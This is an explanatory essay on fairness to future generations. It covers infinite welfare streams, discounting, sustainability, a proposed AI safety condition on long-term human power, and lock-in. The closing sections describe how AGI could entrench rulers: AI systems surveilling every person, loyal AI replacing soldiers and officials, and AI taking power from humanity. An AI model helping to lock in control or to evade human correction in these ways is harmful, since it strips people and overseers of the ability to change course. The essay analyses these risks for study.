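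Under stationarity, a plan that is best today is still best once its first period has passed. A simpler argument than Koopmans's shows how stationarity conflicts with equal treatment. It assumes only that stationarity holds, that any two streams can be compared, and that more welfare in the first period is better. Let G be the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … and let B be the stream 0, 1, 0, 1, ….

Suppose B is at least as good as G. By stationarity, this ranking survives if we put a 0 in front of both, so "0, then B" is at least as good as "0, then G", which is B. But G is "1, then B", which is better than "0, then B", so G is better than B. This contradicts the assumption, so G must rank higher, even though both streams alternate between the same two levels forever. Koopmans's other conditions extend this kind of impatience to swaps of just two periods.

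In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (2018), an earlier version of their 2020 article, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern argue that Koopmans meant his result for a single consumer planning her own future. Impatience is not unjust in that case. But the same mathematics applies to a council that ranks streams of generations, so the council must give up one of the conditions or accept impatience.

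### No continuous ranking and no numerical measure

Dropping stationarity doesn't remove the difficulty. In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) showed that no complete and transitive ranking can be continuous while satisfying finite anonymity and the strong Pareto principle. Continuity here measures the distance between two streams by the largest difference in any one period. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that dropping continuity is not enough either if the ranking has to come from a numerical score. No function can assign every stream a real number that rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses, and stays the same when two generations swap places.

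The proof needs only two welfare levels, 0 and 1:

1. Number all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let stream A(p) give generation n a welfare of 1 if qₙ is less than p, and 0 otherwise.
2. Let B(p) be the same stream with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. By the Pareto principle, B(p) scores higher than A(p), so there is a gap between their scores.
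3. Take a larger number r. Infinitely many fractions lie between p and r, so infinitely many generations have 1 in A(r) and 0 in A(p). If the extra generation in B(p) is one of these, A(r) is better than B(p) for some generations and worse for none. If it isn't, swap its welfare with that of a generation that is. The swap leaves the score of B(p) unchanged, and A(r) is then better for some and worse for none.
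4. The gap for r therefore lies wholly above the gap for p. Every real number between 0 and 1 has its own gap, and every gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers than fractions.

Diamond's result follows from this one when welfare can take any value between 0 and 1. A continuous ranking would make each stream as good as some constant stream, and that constant stream's level would be the original stream's numerical score.

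### Rankings that nobody can describe

A council could rank the streams without scoring them. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive rankings satisfy both finite anonymity and the strong Pareto principle. He started with the pairs that these two principles rank, then used the axiom of choice to extend the ranking to all other pairs. This axiom lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many choices have been made without giving a rule for making them.

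Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, studied complete and transitive rankings of streams in which each generation's welfare can be anything from 0 to 1. He required only finite anonymity and the weak Pareto principle, under which a stream is better if every generation is better off. He showed that the existence of such a ranking can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of set theory plus a weaker form of the axiom of choice that suffices for nearly all of economics. Even with the full axiom of choice, no explicitly defined ranking can be proved to meet the conditions.

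Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar result for streams of 0s and 1s. He assumed finite anonymity and a Pareto principle that requires a strict improvement only when infinitely many generations gain. Any complete and transitive ranking that meets these conditions yields a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets inside the collection and some outside it. No such collection can be described explicitly, so the ranking can't be either, although Lauwers says it certainly exists.

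Greinecker and Nielsen proved that some of these rankings put one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. Their proof, in a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* forthcoming in the same journal, refutes Zame's claim that almost all pairs would tie under any such ranking. The correction leaves Zame's other results intact, so a council still has no way to look up how these rankings order two streams.

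Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, found that an explicit numerical score is possible in some cases under a weaker Pareto principle. Their version requires the score to rise only when a change harms nobody and benefits all but a finite number of generations. With finite anonymity, such a score exists exactly when the possible welfare levels include no set ordered like the integers, which run on without end in both directions. A score therefore exists for the levels 0, 1, 2, 3, …, but not for the full range from 0 to 1, which includes …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ….

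For whole-number levels, the score ranks a stream higher if fewer generations are at the lowest level, and breaks ties by counting generations at the next level up. Once a level occurs infinitely often, higher levels no longer matter. The score satisfies stationarity and stays the same however the generations are reordered, even if infinitely many of them move. But it ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … no higher than 0, 0, 0, …, although every second generation is better off in the first stream.

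### Ways out and what they cost

Suppose the council can either pump out the valley's groundwater or preserve it. Pumping it out gives each of the first ten generations a welfare of 5 and every later generation 1, while preserving it gives every generation 2. The table compares the two plans under several rules. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | Pump | Preserve | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
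| Undiscounted total | infinite | infinite | neither |
| Discounted average, γ = 0.9 per generation | 3.61 | 2 | Pump |
| Overtaking (totals after 100 generations) | 140 | 200 | Preserve |
| Half discounted average, half long-run level | 2.30 | 2 | Pump |
| Average discounted by rank, factor 0.9 | 1 | 2 | Preserve |
| Expected total, 1% risk of extinction per generation | 138 | 200 | Preserve |

Overtaking ranks one stream above another if its running total is higher from some date onwards. The running total for preserving the groundwater is equal after 40 generations and higher after that. The rule satisfies finite anonymity and the strong Pareto principle, but it leaves many pairs unranked. The running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … are equal after every second generation, so neither stays higher. Overtaking can also favour early welfare without a discount rate. It ranks 1, 0,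 0, 0, … above 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … because the second running total approaches 1 but never reaches it. Lauwers notes this result for a similar rule.

There may also be no best plan. In the canal example, Ada's generation should give up more of its 100 sacks the more generations follow. If the future is endless, then for any gift of less than 100 sacks, some larger gift overtakes it, but giving all 100 starves Ada's generation. Arrow used a similar example to restate Koopmans's argument.

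Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no real-number score can preserve the overtaking ranking. Ord therefore uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities. If ω is the value of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, preserving the groundwater is worth 2ω and pumping it out is worth ω + 40. These values can be multiplied by probabilities, which overtaking alone does not allow. A one-half chance of the preserved future, with nothing otherwise, is worth ω, which is 40 less than pumping for certain. But the value of some streams depends on an arbitrary choice in building the number system. The comparisons that hold under every such choice are exactly the ones overtaking makes.

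Another response is to keep discounting but stop it from deciding everything. Graciela Chichilnisky argued in *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997) for a concept of value that treats the present and the future equally. Her *Sustainable Development* (2013) sets out two axioms, which require that neither the present nor the future dictate the ranking. A discounted sum lets the present dictate, because whenever it ranks one welfare stream above another, there is a date after which no changes to the streams could reverse the ranking, provided welfare stays within a fixed range. A long-run average lets the future dictate, because no finite number of generations can affect it.

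Chichilnisky's criterion adds a discounted sum to a term that depends only on the long run. In the groundwater example, Preserve ranks higher if the discounted part has less than 38% of the weight. The two axioms do not fix this weight. The criterion also violates finite anonymity, because its discounted part favours earlier generations.

A rule that adds a long-run term to discounted welfare can, like overtaking, leave the council without a best plan. Suppose every generation has a welfare of 1 until one of them builds a canal. The builders have 0 and everyone after them has 2. With a discount factor γ of 0.4 per generation, which is a discount rate of about 3% a year, the builders' loss outweighs the discounted gains to later generations, and delaying the canal makes the net loss smaller. Never building it leaves the long-run level at 1 instead of 2. If the long-run term has enough weight,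 building the canal at some point is better than never building it, but a later date is always better than an earlier one.

Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim proposed discounting by rank in 2012. Their rule sorts generations from worst off to best off and gives each one less weight than the one before it in that order. When welfare always grows, the worst off are also the earliest, so the result looks like ordinary discounting. When welfare falls, later generations get more weight. Dates don't affect the weights, but as with Dubey and Laguzzi's score, large gains can leave the score unchanged. In the groundwater example, infinitely many generations have a welfare of 1, so the sorting never reaches the ten that have 5, and the score would be the same if those ten had 1 or 1,000.

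Extinction discounting weights each generation only by its chance of existing. Preserve ranks above Pump if the risk of extinction is below about 2.8% per generation. Stern's figure of 0.1% a year amounts to almost 3.0% over thirty years, so Pump narrowly ranks higher.

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern show that this rule is coherent if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and each person's welfare has an upper and a lower limit. The first assumption can easily fail. If the risk of extinction is 1% per generation and the population grows by 2%, each generation's expected size is larger than the last, and the expected total is infinite. The assumption also fails if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that humanity never dies out. Both plans then have infinite expected totals, so the council again cannot use the totals to choose between them.

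### Endless histories of power

Without discounting, when η = 1, each period in which P is 10 adds 2^(−10), or about 0.001, to the sum inside T, and each period in which P is 0 adds 1. Whether P stays at 10 or at 0 forever, the sum is infinite and T is minus infinity. The same is true of every endless history in which P stays below some fixed limit. P always has such a limit when the list of goals is finite, because nobody can do better than attain every goal for certain.

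The formula in this form does worse than produce ties, because a machine that used it would choose certain extinction over any chance of an endless future. L averages the sums over possible histories, so a plan with even a tiny chance of an endless history also scores minus infinity. A plan that is certain to end humanity tomorrow gets a finite score, because the formula counts nothing after the end.

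Heitzig and Potham avoid these problems by assuming a finite game that never returns to an earlier state, which they describe as a simplification. A different formula would not be enough to extend their measure to endless histories. Basu and Mitra's theorem shows that if P can take at least two values, no formula can give every endless history a real number, rise with power in every period and stay the same when periods are swapped.

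The Impatience axiom would also be largely redundant there, because Heitzig and Potham's other axioms include a form of stationarity and require T to rise with power in every period. The argument about G and B then applies, so a history in which P alternates between 2 and 0 must score higher if it starts with 2.

Even in a finite game, the ranking with γ = 1 can depend on where the model ends. Suppose one history has a P of 5 for ten periods and 1 afterwards, while another has a P of 2 throughout. With η = 1 and no discounting, T is higher for the first history if the model stops after 18 periods or fewer, and higher for the second if it runs longer. With discounting and no last period, the first scores higher if γ is below about 0.927, and the second if γ is above that.

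## What does fairness to future generations require besides a large total?

A future can have a large total because one generation sacrificed its welfare for all the others. Suppose people in the valley have always lived at a welfare level of 4, and the council is choosing a plan for the next four generations. A large canal would take almost everything the first generation has and make every later one rich. Small canals would spread the sacrifice over several generations. A quarry would make two generations rich, but its waste would ruin the river for the third.

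| Plan | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Large canal | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 37 | 1 |
| Small canals | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 27 | 3 |
| Quarry | 12 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 34 | 1 |

The two plans with the highest totals each leave one generation at 1, even though the totals count all generations equally. Discounting only changes which generation that is. With a discount factor of 0.85 per generation, the quarry beats the large canal by 28.4 to 27.2, so the third generation is ruined instead of the first.

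### Protecting the worst-off generation

In 1974 the economist Robert Solow examined a rule that makes the worst-off generation as well off as possible. Under this rule, the council should carry on, because every other plan leaves someone below 4. The rule prevents both sacrifices, but it also keeps a poor valley poor for ever. Solow acknowledged that it needs a starting stock of capital large enough for a decent life.

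Cairns and Martinet (2013), in *An Environmental-Economic Measure of Sustainable Development*, showed why growth conflicts with the worst-off rule. They define the sustainable level as the highest level that every generation from now on could have, which is 4 when the council makes its choice. They proved that, apart from some special cases, this level rises only while people live below it. Growth out of poverty therefore requires somebody to accept less than the rule would give them. People also have to invest well, because a generation could live at 3 and still leave its successors worse off if the canal it dug silted up.

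Rawls gave priority to the worst off among contemporaries, but between generations he applied a "just savings principle" instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that this principle requires a society to save until it can establish and maintain just institutions. After that, the society has no duty to grow richer, though each generation should leave the next at least the equivalent of what it received.

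To find the right rate of saving, Rawls imagines people who know that they all belong to one generation but don't know which. They choose the rule that they would want every earlier generation to have followed. They have reason to reject the large canal because they might live first, and to reject carrying on because they might live fourth. If just institutions need a level of 6, the small canals seem to fit best, since the valley passes that level in the third generation and nobody has to live at 1. But Rawls's principle doesn't determine whether the first generation should live at 3 or at 2.5.

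Sufficientarians hold that it matters most that everyone has enough. Suppose 6 is enough. No plan gets all four generations there, so the council needs a way to compare plans that fall short. If it counts the generations that have enough, the large canal and the quarry tie for first with three each. If it adds up how far each generation falls short, the small canals are best, with a total shortfall of 4, compared with 5 each for the large canal and the quarry and 8 for carrying on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both methods can sacrifice the worst off to help people who are better off but still lack enough, and describes a third that gives people more weight the further they are from having enough.

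Sufficiency limits what later people can demand, because nobody has to fall below the sufficiency line to give them a trivial improvement. Its main weakness is the choice of line. Critics such as the philosopher Richard Arneson object that any particular level is arbitrary, and if the line is at 6, it is hard to believe that much changes between 5.9 and 6.

### Sustainability

In 1987 a United Nations commission chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of later generations to meet theirs. *Are We Consuming Too Much?* (Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) turned this into a test. The sum of discounted welfare from the present onwards, V, must not fall as time passes.

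V holds steady or rises as long as a society maintains its "productive base", which includes machines, skills, natural resources, knowledge and institutions. If the valley loses timber worth £5 million and gains schools worth £7 million, the base has grown by £2 million. These prices must reflect what each asset contributes to welfare now and later, which is very hard to estimate. Ecologists in particular worry that economists overrate how easily people can replace a forest with something else. When the population changes, the result can also depend on whether V measures total or average welfare.

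Arrow and colleagues acknowledge the test's limits. It measures the change in V, not its level, so a society can pass while remaining miserable. Passing today also doesn't guarantee passing tomorrow, or that later people will be as well off as people are now. The quarry illustrates the last two points. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the fourth generation's level continues for ever. If the people now living at 4 approve the quarry, V rises from 84.3 in their time to 89.2 in the next generation's, so they pass. V then falls to 85.8 in the third generation's time, so the second generation fails, and the third generation lives at 1.

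*Accounting for Sustainability*, whose subtitle calls it a dissenting opinion, objects to using discounted welfare for this purpose. It proposes valuing assets by their effect on the highest sustainable level instead, but concedes that nobody can yet calculate such prices for a real economy. Cairns and Martinet similarly require that the sustainable level never fall. The quarry fails their test immediately because the third generation can't escape the waste once it is in the river, and the level that everyone could have therefore falls from 4 to 1.

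The large canal passes both tests because everything improves after the first generation's sacrifice. Sustainability protects people from their predecessors' greed, but fairness also requires a separate limit on how much a generation must give up for its successors.

### Keeping options open

Some standards concern what later people can do rather than how well they will live. In *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989), the lawyer Edith Brown Weiss argued that each generation holds the Earth in trust. One of her principles, the conservation of options, requires each generation to preserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources so that later people can solve their own problems and pursue their own values. Her other two principles concern the quality of the environment and fair access to what earlier generations left.

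The philosopher Brian Barry defended the more flexible standard that later generations should have opportunities at least as good as ours. On his view, people may use up oil if they compensate with technology or capital that lets their successors produce as much. The council could replace a wetland with a good enough power station under Barry's standard, but under Brown Weiss's the lost wetland would count against the council even if everyone became richer.

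Barry's standard is more practical, since no generation can live without using something up. But it assumes we know which replacements later people will accept. Brown Weiss's principle makes fewer assumptions about their tastes, but it depends on counting options, which is difficult. For example, the council could preserve a hundred kinds of barley while giving away the right to decide who uses the river.

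### May one generation bind the next?

In *Rights of Man* (1791), Thomas Paine attacked Edmund Burke's claim that the English Parliament of 1688 had committed the people and their descendants to the monarchy for ever. He argued that every generation must be as free to act for itself as the ones before it, and called governing from beyond the grave a form of tyranny.

Thomas Jefferson had already proposed a time limit based on a similar idea in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He used mortality tables to calculate that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every law, constitution and public debt should lapse after that time, because the people who had agreed to them would no longer be a majority. He didn't think that a power to repeal old laws was enough, since factions and unequal representation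 can prevent a majority from using it.

Madison replied in February 1790 that a government that kept expiring would lose people's respect and might leave a gap with no government. He thought property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared their end. He also argued that some debts, such as those from the war that won American independence, pay for things that benefit later generations, who can fairly be asked to share the cost.

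Madison's objections seem decisive against letting everything lapse at once. Nobody would plant an orchard in the valley if all land titles ended in two years. His objections are much weaker against a rule that lets later councils buy back the river at a fair price. Jefferson's remaining point is that a formal right of repeal protects people only if they can use it.

Expiry dates also do nothing about effects that don't depend on law. Barrett and Schmidt note that most of the carbon dioxide we emit today will leave the atmosphere within 200 years, but 20–35% can remain for thousands of years longer. Institutions can also outlast the authority that created them, as in former colonies that still struggle with the dysfunctional institutions their colonisers set up.

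### Power over people who cannot answer back

Republican political philosophers, such as Philip Pettit, define domination as being subject to someone else's unchecked power. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind at any time. John Nolt argued in *Greenhouse Gas Emission and the Domination of Posterity* (2011) that people alive today dominate future people in this sense. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman has examined the same idea for both constitutions and the climate.

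The balance of power can shift between people who are alive at the same time, but not between people whose lives don't overlap. We can leave people in the distant future with poisoned rivers, and they can't vote against us, strike, take us to court or refuse to trade. Some philosophers think only someone who can enforce or waive a right can hold one, and they infer that people in the distant future have no rights against us. Others think a right protects its holder's interest whether or not the holder can enforce it. On this view, people who can't defend themselves especially need protection.

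The obvious objection is that earlier generations can't avoid having this power. Even a generation that did nothing would be deciding what to leave behind, and it seems pointless to condemn people for something they can't help. Defenders can reply that the wrong lies in leaving the power unchecked, and that people do control how many of their actions are irreversible and whether anyone can hold them to a rule. This reply is reasonable, but other living people have to operate the checks, and they may share the interests of those they check. Also, a rule strong enough to restrain every council for a century binds the later councils it is meant to protect.

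The formula for long-term power measures what people will probably be able to attain, not domination directly. Later people can therefore score nearly as high as secure people even if their predecessors could ruin them, as long as those predecessors almost certainly won't. This omission matters most if that prediction is wrong.

### A condition on long-term power

The safety rule that Heitzig and Potham suggest for an assistant with some other task compares the expected future with one in which P stays at today's level for ever. With ρ = 1, and V now standing for the value they give to each state of the world (lower is better), the condition is

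E[V(s′)] ≤ 2^(−ηP(s)) / (1 − γ)

where s is the present state and s′ is the next one. The right-hand side is the value of an endless future in which P never changes.

This is closely related to the test that Arrow and colleagues use, although Heitzig and Potham don't make the connection. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

E[V(s′)] ≤ 2^(−ηP(s)) + γ E[V(s′)] = V(s)

The condition requires that the expected value of the future not fall from one step to the next. Arrow and colleagues set the same requirement for welfare.

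It therefore has similar gaps. Suppose the numbers in the valley's table are bits of aggregate power, P, with η = 1, γ = 0.9 and the fourth generation's level continuing for ever. People start with a P of 4, so the limit is 10/16, or 0.625. The plans score as follows:

| Plan | E[V(s′)] | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| Small canals | 0.160 | Yes |
| Quarry | 0.420 | Yes |
| Large canal | 0.502 | Yes |
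| Carry on | 0.625 | Yes, exactly at the limit |

A system that maximised long-term power would choose the small canals, because aversion to inequality between periods counts heavily against the plans that ruin a generation. But a system that only had to meet the condition could choose any of the four plans.

A low starting level also makes the condition easy to meet. If a dictator has already reduced P to −5, the system can help keep it there indefinitely and still meet the condition.

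Averaging over possible futures also hides bad outcomes. Suppose an action will permanently raise P by 3 bits if it goes well and permanently lower it by 3 bits if it goes badly. With η = 1, the condition permits the action if the chance of the bad outcome is at most 1 in 9, and with η = 2 the limit is 1 in 65. Even under the stricter limit, people who never agreed to the gamble might object to it.

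The condition also inherits the formula's bias towards histories that end early, because only its right-hand side goes on for ever. For example, if the model stops after ten periods and γ is 0.99, an action that lowers P by about 3 bits in every period can be permissible.

The condition can also be impossible to meet. Once the quarry has raised P to 12, the coming fall to 1 makes every action impermissible, including the best available clean-up. Heitzig and Potham warn that constraints on long-term power may be infeasible. A system would then need another rule for choosing the least bad action. Protecting a single generation from ruin would also require a separate minimum for each period.

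### Whom does a bad policy harm?

Large policies change which people are born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a European Commission finding that Erasmus, a student exchange programme with more than 15 million participants since 1987, may have led to over a million births. Most of those children would probably not exist if their parents had stayed at home. A quarry would similarly change who is born in the valley.

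After a few generations, perhaps nobody in the valley would have existed without the quarry. Suppose Dora belongs to the third generation and has a life at level 1, which is poor but still worth living. If the council had rejected the quarry, she would never have existed, so approving it doesn't seem to have made her worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

Some philosophers accept that people like Dora have no complaint. Others argue that the council can violate her rights without harming her, much as someone can break a promise to a person who ends up no worse off. A narrower reply is that the problem arises only when a person would not have existed without the policy. If the council could have opened the quarry and stored the waste safely without changing who was born, Dora can complain about the waste.

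A fourth reply changes the definition of harm. On the threshold view, the council harms Dora if it causes her to exist below a level that she is entitled to, even though she could not have existed above it. Sufficiency can supply that level. But on its own, the threshold view implies that stealing a rich man's car doesn't harm him if he still has more than enough. One could therefore say that an act harms someone if it leaves them below the threshold or makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

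This combined definition conflicts with another of Parfit's ideas. He imagined two medical programmes that would prevent the same disability in equally many children. One treats women who are already pregnant, and the other advises women to delay conception, so that they have different, healthy children. There is money for only one, and Parfit thought it made no moral difference which we cancel. On the combined definition, cancelling the treatment during pregnancy may be worse, because it also makes particular children worse off than they would have been.

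The simplest solution, suggested by Parfit's own view, is to compare outcomes without considering who is in them. A third generation at 1 is then worse than a third generation made up of different people at 4. Totals, averages and most of the standards above already work this way. But when the plans also differ in how many people will live, all the disagreements of population ethics arise again.

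None of this explains why it would be bad if nobody came after us, since people who never exist have no rights to violate. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggests that much of what we value, such as research or a tradition, depends on other people carrying it on. This gives the living a reason to care whether humanity continues, but no way to work out how much they should sacrifice for it.

### Laws and institutions

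The legal researchers Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler counted 81 of 196 national constitutions that mentioned future generations by 2021. Only about 32 of them imposed a duty. Countries have also tried to give future generations a representative in government. From 2001 to 2006, Israel's parliament had a commissioner who could comment on bills and ask for time to examine them. Parliament then let the post lapse, which shows how easily current legislators can remove a check on themselves.

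Wales went further with its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The Act requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a commissioner who can review what they do and make recommendations, which they must respond to publicly but don't have to follow. In 2019 a High Court judge described the Act's central duty as deliberately vague and aspirational, and refused to let a challenge to a school closure proceed on the basis of that duty.

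Evaluations of the Act have been mixed. In 2020 the Auditor General for Wales found examples of better long-term planning but said that public bodies needed to apply the Act more consistently. In 2021 a committee of the Welsh parliament reported that short-term funding and a confusing set of overlapping bodies were holding it back. In 2025 the Auditor General concluded that the Act was still not bringing about the system-wide change intended. It is difficult to know how much of the improvement would have happened without the Act, because there is no comparable case to measure it against.

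Courts have had more effect where a law gives living people enforceable rights. In March 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the reduction in emissions until after 2030, when sudden deep cuts could severely restrict people's freedom. Parliament responded within months with stricter targets. The court's reasoning is close to the idea of conserving options, but it relied on the rights of living complainants, many of them young, and people born a century from now can't bring such a case.

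In September 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which governments promised to take future people's interests into account. The declaration is not legally binding. The Assembly plans to review progress at the session that opens in September 2028.

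## What is lock-in, and how long could it last?

Jefferson wanted laws to lapse after 19 years so that they wouldn't outlive the majority that had agreed to them. Writers on lock-in consider arrangements that could last for millions of years. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues in detail that arrangements could last that long. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human can.

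### Persistence and path-dependence

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world very stable if a much better-informed observer, such as someone who had watched millions of civilisations like ours, would think it very likely to persist for a very long time. A feature becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run form was quite uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards.

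These two ideas don't always apply together. Suppose the council adopts an unbreakable rule that the river passes to a different family every thirty years, in a fixed order. No family keeps the river, but anyone can work out who will own it in a thousand years, so the rule has locked in its ownership. The river's downhill flow will persist, but no event locked it in, because nobody was ever unsure about it.

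In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord described lock-in as making key aspects of civilisation almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. For example, an AI system might be able to change a law but never do so because its designers made it averse to the change. They admit that their own definition has the drawback of treating a rash decision the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and is still willing to change its mind.

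William MacAskill prefers a broader concept in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). An event has persistent path-dependent effects if it meets three conditions:

- It could easily have gone differently.
- Its effects will last, on average, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.
- It changes how good we should expect the distant future to be.

For example, it might matter permanently whether the United States or China becomes dominant after advanced AI arrives, even if the winner's system of government keeps changing. MacAskill regards lock-in as a large amount of path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two. His third condition excludes trivial cases, such as a flag that nobody will ever change but that makes the future neither better nor worse.

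### Values, rulers and institutions

Rulers, institutions and values can each be locked in. Ada's family could control the river for ever while changing its mind about what to do with it. An elected council could last for ever while its members and their aims change. The belief that rivers exist to be dammed could outlast both the family and the council. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than whether any particular person or regime lasts.

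One kind of lock-in can support another. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes how values and institutions reinforce each other, and cites research that traces present differences in values to institutions that disappeared long ago.

Lock-in need not be bad, since people might want to permanently secure basic human rights or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Some stability may even be necessary to stop bad values from taking over permanently.

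*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought, 2026) uses the example of insurance to point out that early agreements can also benefit everyone who makes them. If Ada and Ben don't know whose land will flood, both can gain by agreeing to share the losses. After the flood, the one whose land stayed dry has no reason to agree. The argument for waiting is that people may know more later.

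### Why past regimes ended

Regimes that expected to last have mostly failed to do so. Finnveden and colleagues list four main reasons why governments have fallen or changed course, and argue that advanced AI could weaken each reason.

| Source of change | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | One government or alliance dominates the world |
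| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the direction of communist states | Rulers live much longer, or AI systems that don't age take over |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Major discoveries run out, or one power controls them |
| Rebellion | Armies have launched coups or let them succeed | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and officials |

The evidence on how much ageing prevents lock-in is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Longer lives would therefore add little to most dictators' time in power unless the other threats to their rule also disappeared.

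### Preserving goals, carrying them out and preventing disruption

The argument that lock-in is feasible has three steps. The first is that an institution with AGI could preserve its goals exactly, by storing whole minds that understand those goals and consulting them about new cases. Writing preserves only part of what people think. For example, we can't ask the Bible's authors about technologies they never imagined.

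An institution can also correct errors in digital copies almost perfectly. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of corruption in a year, and the institution compares the copies annually and restores the majority value. With three copies, the chance of losing a given bit in a year is about 0.03%. With 31 copies, the chance of even one lasting error in a trillion bits over a million years is about 1 in 380,000. These figures assume that errors occur independently in each copy, so the institution must also keep the copies far enough apart that no single earthquake or fire can destroy them all.

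The institution also needs AI systems that carry out these goals faithfully. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face a relatively easy version of the problem. Its systems would need only human-level ability, and their goals would only have to be close to what their makers intended. The systems could also be slow and expensive, because the institution could ban rivals.

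Systems that learn might gradually change their goals. The institution could restart an original copy whenever a hard case came up. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. The institution could also give several copies the evidence in different orders, compare their answers, and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. If it still feared drift, it could forbid philosophy or stop technological progress.

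Finally, the institution has to survive disasters and enemies. Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster destroys humanity or permanently ends civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. An institution that faced the same risk would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. To have a 90% chance, it would have to keep the risk from all causes below about 1 in 95,000 per century. Finnveden and colleagues argue, however, that natural disasters would threaten AI systems much less than us, because AI systems don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power through years without sunlight.

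The institution could guard against human enemies by assigning an AI system to watch each person constantly. By the estimates they use, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. That comes to about $88,000 a year for each person watched, or $880 if computing becomes a hundred times cheaper. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space to found a rival.

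This last step starts from an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. The argument covers how such an institution might keep its dominance, not how it would gain it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that a large majority of the world's powers agree to set it up.

They consider the first and third steps solid and the second less certain, since they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it by stagnating. To last billions of years, it would have to leave Earth and might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

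Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that lock-in is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would create an institution that they couldn't later change, or perhaps most people would reach similar values after enough thought. They also do not claim that lock-in would take great effort, since values might stop changing on their own if people stopped ageing, technology stopped advancing and AI systems served any goal equally well.

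### MacAskill's mechanisms

MacAskill builds on this argument and describes other developments that could give people lasting control. Two countries could bind each other with a treaty that AGI enforces. Immortal rulers would never have to hand over power. He imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

People may also become able to choose the values of new beings, whether AI systems or their own children. A dictator who had designed his subjects to support him would not need to watch them. Even in a free society, choosing the values of new beings could slow moral progress if progress depends on new generations thinking afresh. Adults might also edit their own minds, for example to make their faith immune to evidence.

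Other developments would remove sources of disruption. A world with one dominant power would have no foreign rivals, and a dictator could avoid ever hearing an opposing argument. Space settlement could have a similar effect if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. The first owners of a star system could then keep it indefinitely, so the way systems are first allocated, such as by auction or by letting people claim what they reach, could determine who has power from then on.

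Lock-in can happen gradually. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such terms add up to more than a million years. A government with a 99% chance of surviving each term has an 84% chance of surviving all seventeen, and one with a 95% chance per term has a 42% chance. The doubling is essential, because if every term lasted only 10 years, a government with a 99% chance of surviving each one would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

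MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the future's value by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. The expected variance would fall by a third if events moved the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21 in one direction or the other. It would fall by the same amount if events had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise left the odds at 50–50.

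He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. The figure is his own judgement, not the result of a model, and it depends on advanced AI arriving soon. He cites forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100.

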